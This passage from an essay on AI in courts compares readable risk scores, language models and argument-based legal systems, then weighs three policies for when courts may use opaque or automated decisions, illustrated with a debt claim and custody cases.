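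*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train. A court builds a risk tool once and uses it for years, so longer training time is a poor reason to choose an opaque tool.

### Why this does not settle the question for language models

All these comparisons use data in tables. Before a model is used, someone has turned each defendant's file into columns such as age and number of arrests, and those columns already contain most of the useful information. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data of this kind.

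A language model receives the case file itself. "She paid the bill after the company threatened to sue" and "the company threatened to sue after she paid the bill" use much the same words, but only the second suggests that the claim was unfounded from the start. A short list of points cannot capture such differences across thousands of pages, and no readable model writes judgments that a court could compare with a language model's. Metikoš and Van Domselaar therefore warn that requiring readable models could ban language models from court proceedings altogether.

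As a compromise, a court could use the language model only to fill in a table and let a readable rule decide the case. The model might enter "payment: none" for the customer with the €1,900 bill. She could see that entry and use her bank statement to have the entry corrected, without knowing why the model missed the payment. This works as long as the table has a column for every fact that matters. In Harris County, the decisions that simple formulas failed to match often depended on details that nobody had recorded as data.

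### Building a decision out of arguments

Argument-based legal AI starts from stated rules and objections instead of patterns in old cases. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) considers it the best fit for law, because legal rules have exceptions and the parties dispute how they apply. Such a system can represent a precedent as three rules: one favouring the claimant, one favouring the defendant, and a priority rule that determines which prevails if both apply.

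In the debt case, the company could rely on a rule that someone who signed a contract and received an invoice owes the money. The customer relies on a rule that someone who has paid owes nothing. This second rule takes priority. Her bank statement shows that she paid, so the claim fails. The company then objects that she paid a different firm. If she does not answer this objection, her argument fails and the claim succeeds. If she produces a letter in which the company told her to pay that firm, the objection fails and she wins.

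The software can work this out mechanically. It accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one defeats, and repeats until nothing changes. If arguments remain undecided because two of them defeat each other and no priority rule applies, a judge has to choose.

The customer can challenge such a decision by adding a missing fact, disputing how the system states a rule, arguing that the priority is wrong, or raising an objection the system left out. Her challenge addresses what produced the result, because the system calculates the result from the arguments she is disputing. A method such as LORE instead infers an if-then rule from how an opaque system's outputs respond to changed inputs, so the rule may misdescribe the system.

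Systems that use formal rules take work to build and maintain. People have to translate statutes and precedents into rules, which Prajescu and Confalonieri call a complex task, and revise them whenever the law changes. With 40 rules, there are 780 pairs that might conflict. A person also still has to interpret vague terms such as "reasonable excuse". Language models could reduce the work by drafting the rules and extracting the facts, provided that lawyers check the results, which would offset some of the time saved. Prajescu and Confalonieri also say that these systems still need testing in real courts.

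### Three policies for courts

Courts could permit only readable systems. The best reason to do so is that outsiders can then find faults the court missed, as anyone could have done by comparing the Dutch OxRec software with its published formula. Readable risk scores are only slightly less accurate than others, so courts have little excuse for using any other kind.

The objection to using only explainable systems is that some people would lose cases that a more accurate system would have decided correctly. Suppose a readable system gets 8 per cent of 20,000 claims a year wrong and an opaque one gets 6 per cent wrong, a difference of 400 errors. The readable system is still the better choice if its clarity helps people get over 400 more errors corrected than they would with the opaque one. Metikoš and Van Domselaar think that effective contesting might make up for lost accuracy, but they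 give no figures.

Rudin's own proposal is narrower and would ban an opaque system only where a readable one performs equally well. A company could then argue for years about whether scores of 0.751 and 0.759 count as equal. Her weaker alternative avoids that dispute by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque system to report how accurate readable methods are. A readable-only rule suits risk scores, deadlines and undisputed debts, where people can state the relevant facts in advance.

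Another policy would allow opaque systems if the court tests them, discloses their use and results, and offers a rehearing from scratch. The main argument for this policy is that it would reduce delay. Suppose a court receives 20,000 claims a year and its judges can decide 10,000. After three years, 30,000 claims are waiting, and a new one will take three years to reach a judge. For a small business that needs its €1,900, a perfect hearing in three years may be worth less than a decision this month from a system that is right 94 per cent of the time.

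Judges also don't treat all the claims that reach them equally. The Harris County magistrates, for example, often decided similar cases differently. A stable system would decide similar cases the same way, though it would also repeat any mistake in all of them.

This policy protects only people who use the safeguards, and many will not. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point to scandals such as Australia's welfare debts, in which seemingly simple automated decisions did the most damage to people with little money or time to fight them. The policy therefore suits modest money claims, where the court can delay enforcement until after a rehearing and repay any money it wrongly took. It does not suit decisions about custody, because the court cannot give back time a person has spent locked up.

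The last option is to forbid automated systems from making final decisions. Manchanda, Rudin and colleagues oppose opaque models in criminal justice, but they do not want readable ones to replace judges either. A judge can respond to a fact that no developer foresaw, such as the accident that left the man in the burglary case unable to walk.

On its own, though, this ban does nothing about opaque decision aids, so the man's unexplained 55 per cent could still influence the judge. The ban would also cause delay by making judges sign thousands of undisputed payment orders, to which they would give hardly any thought. It makes most sense for custody, sentencing and disputes about open standards such as reasonableness.

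A court can adopt both this ban and the readable-only rule, since the ban concerns who decides and the rule concerns the software. It should adopt both for custody and sentencing, at least where it uses risk scores, because it loses very little accuracy and the defendant gets something he can check. The case for letting opaque systems make final decisions is much weaker. It depends on a real backlog, a measured error rate and rehearings that people actually use. A court that lacks even one of these should leave disputed claims to judges.

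### Settling it before the court buys the system

Whichever policy a court chooses, it needs access that a supplier may not want to give. In the dissertation *Enabling contestation*, Metikoš therefore argues that courts should take technical and organisational measures while a system is in development. The right to an explanation would then be a requirement for the system's design, as well as something a litigant can invoke after the decision.

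For a risk tool, this could mean publishing the points and giving each defendant the values entered about him. For a language model, the contract could guarantee the access that independent testers need. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that developers may refuse such terms or charge more for them, and that a court building its own system would have to hire and train staff.

A readable method is not enough without this planning. Catalonia's prison tool uses one, but Singh and Castillo write that prisoners and the staff who assess them typically cannot see the scoring rule behind such tools. Publishing the rule would cost almost nothing.
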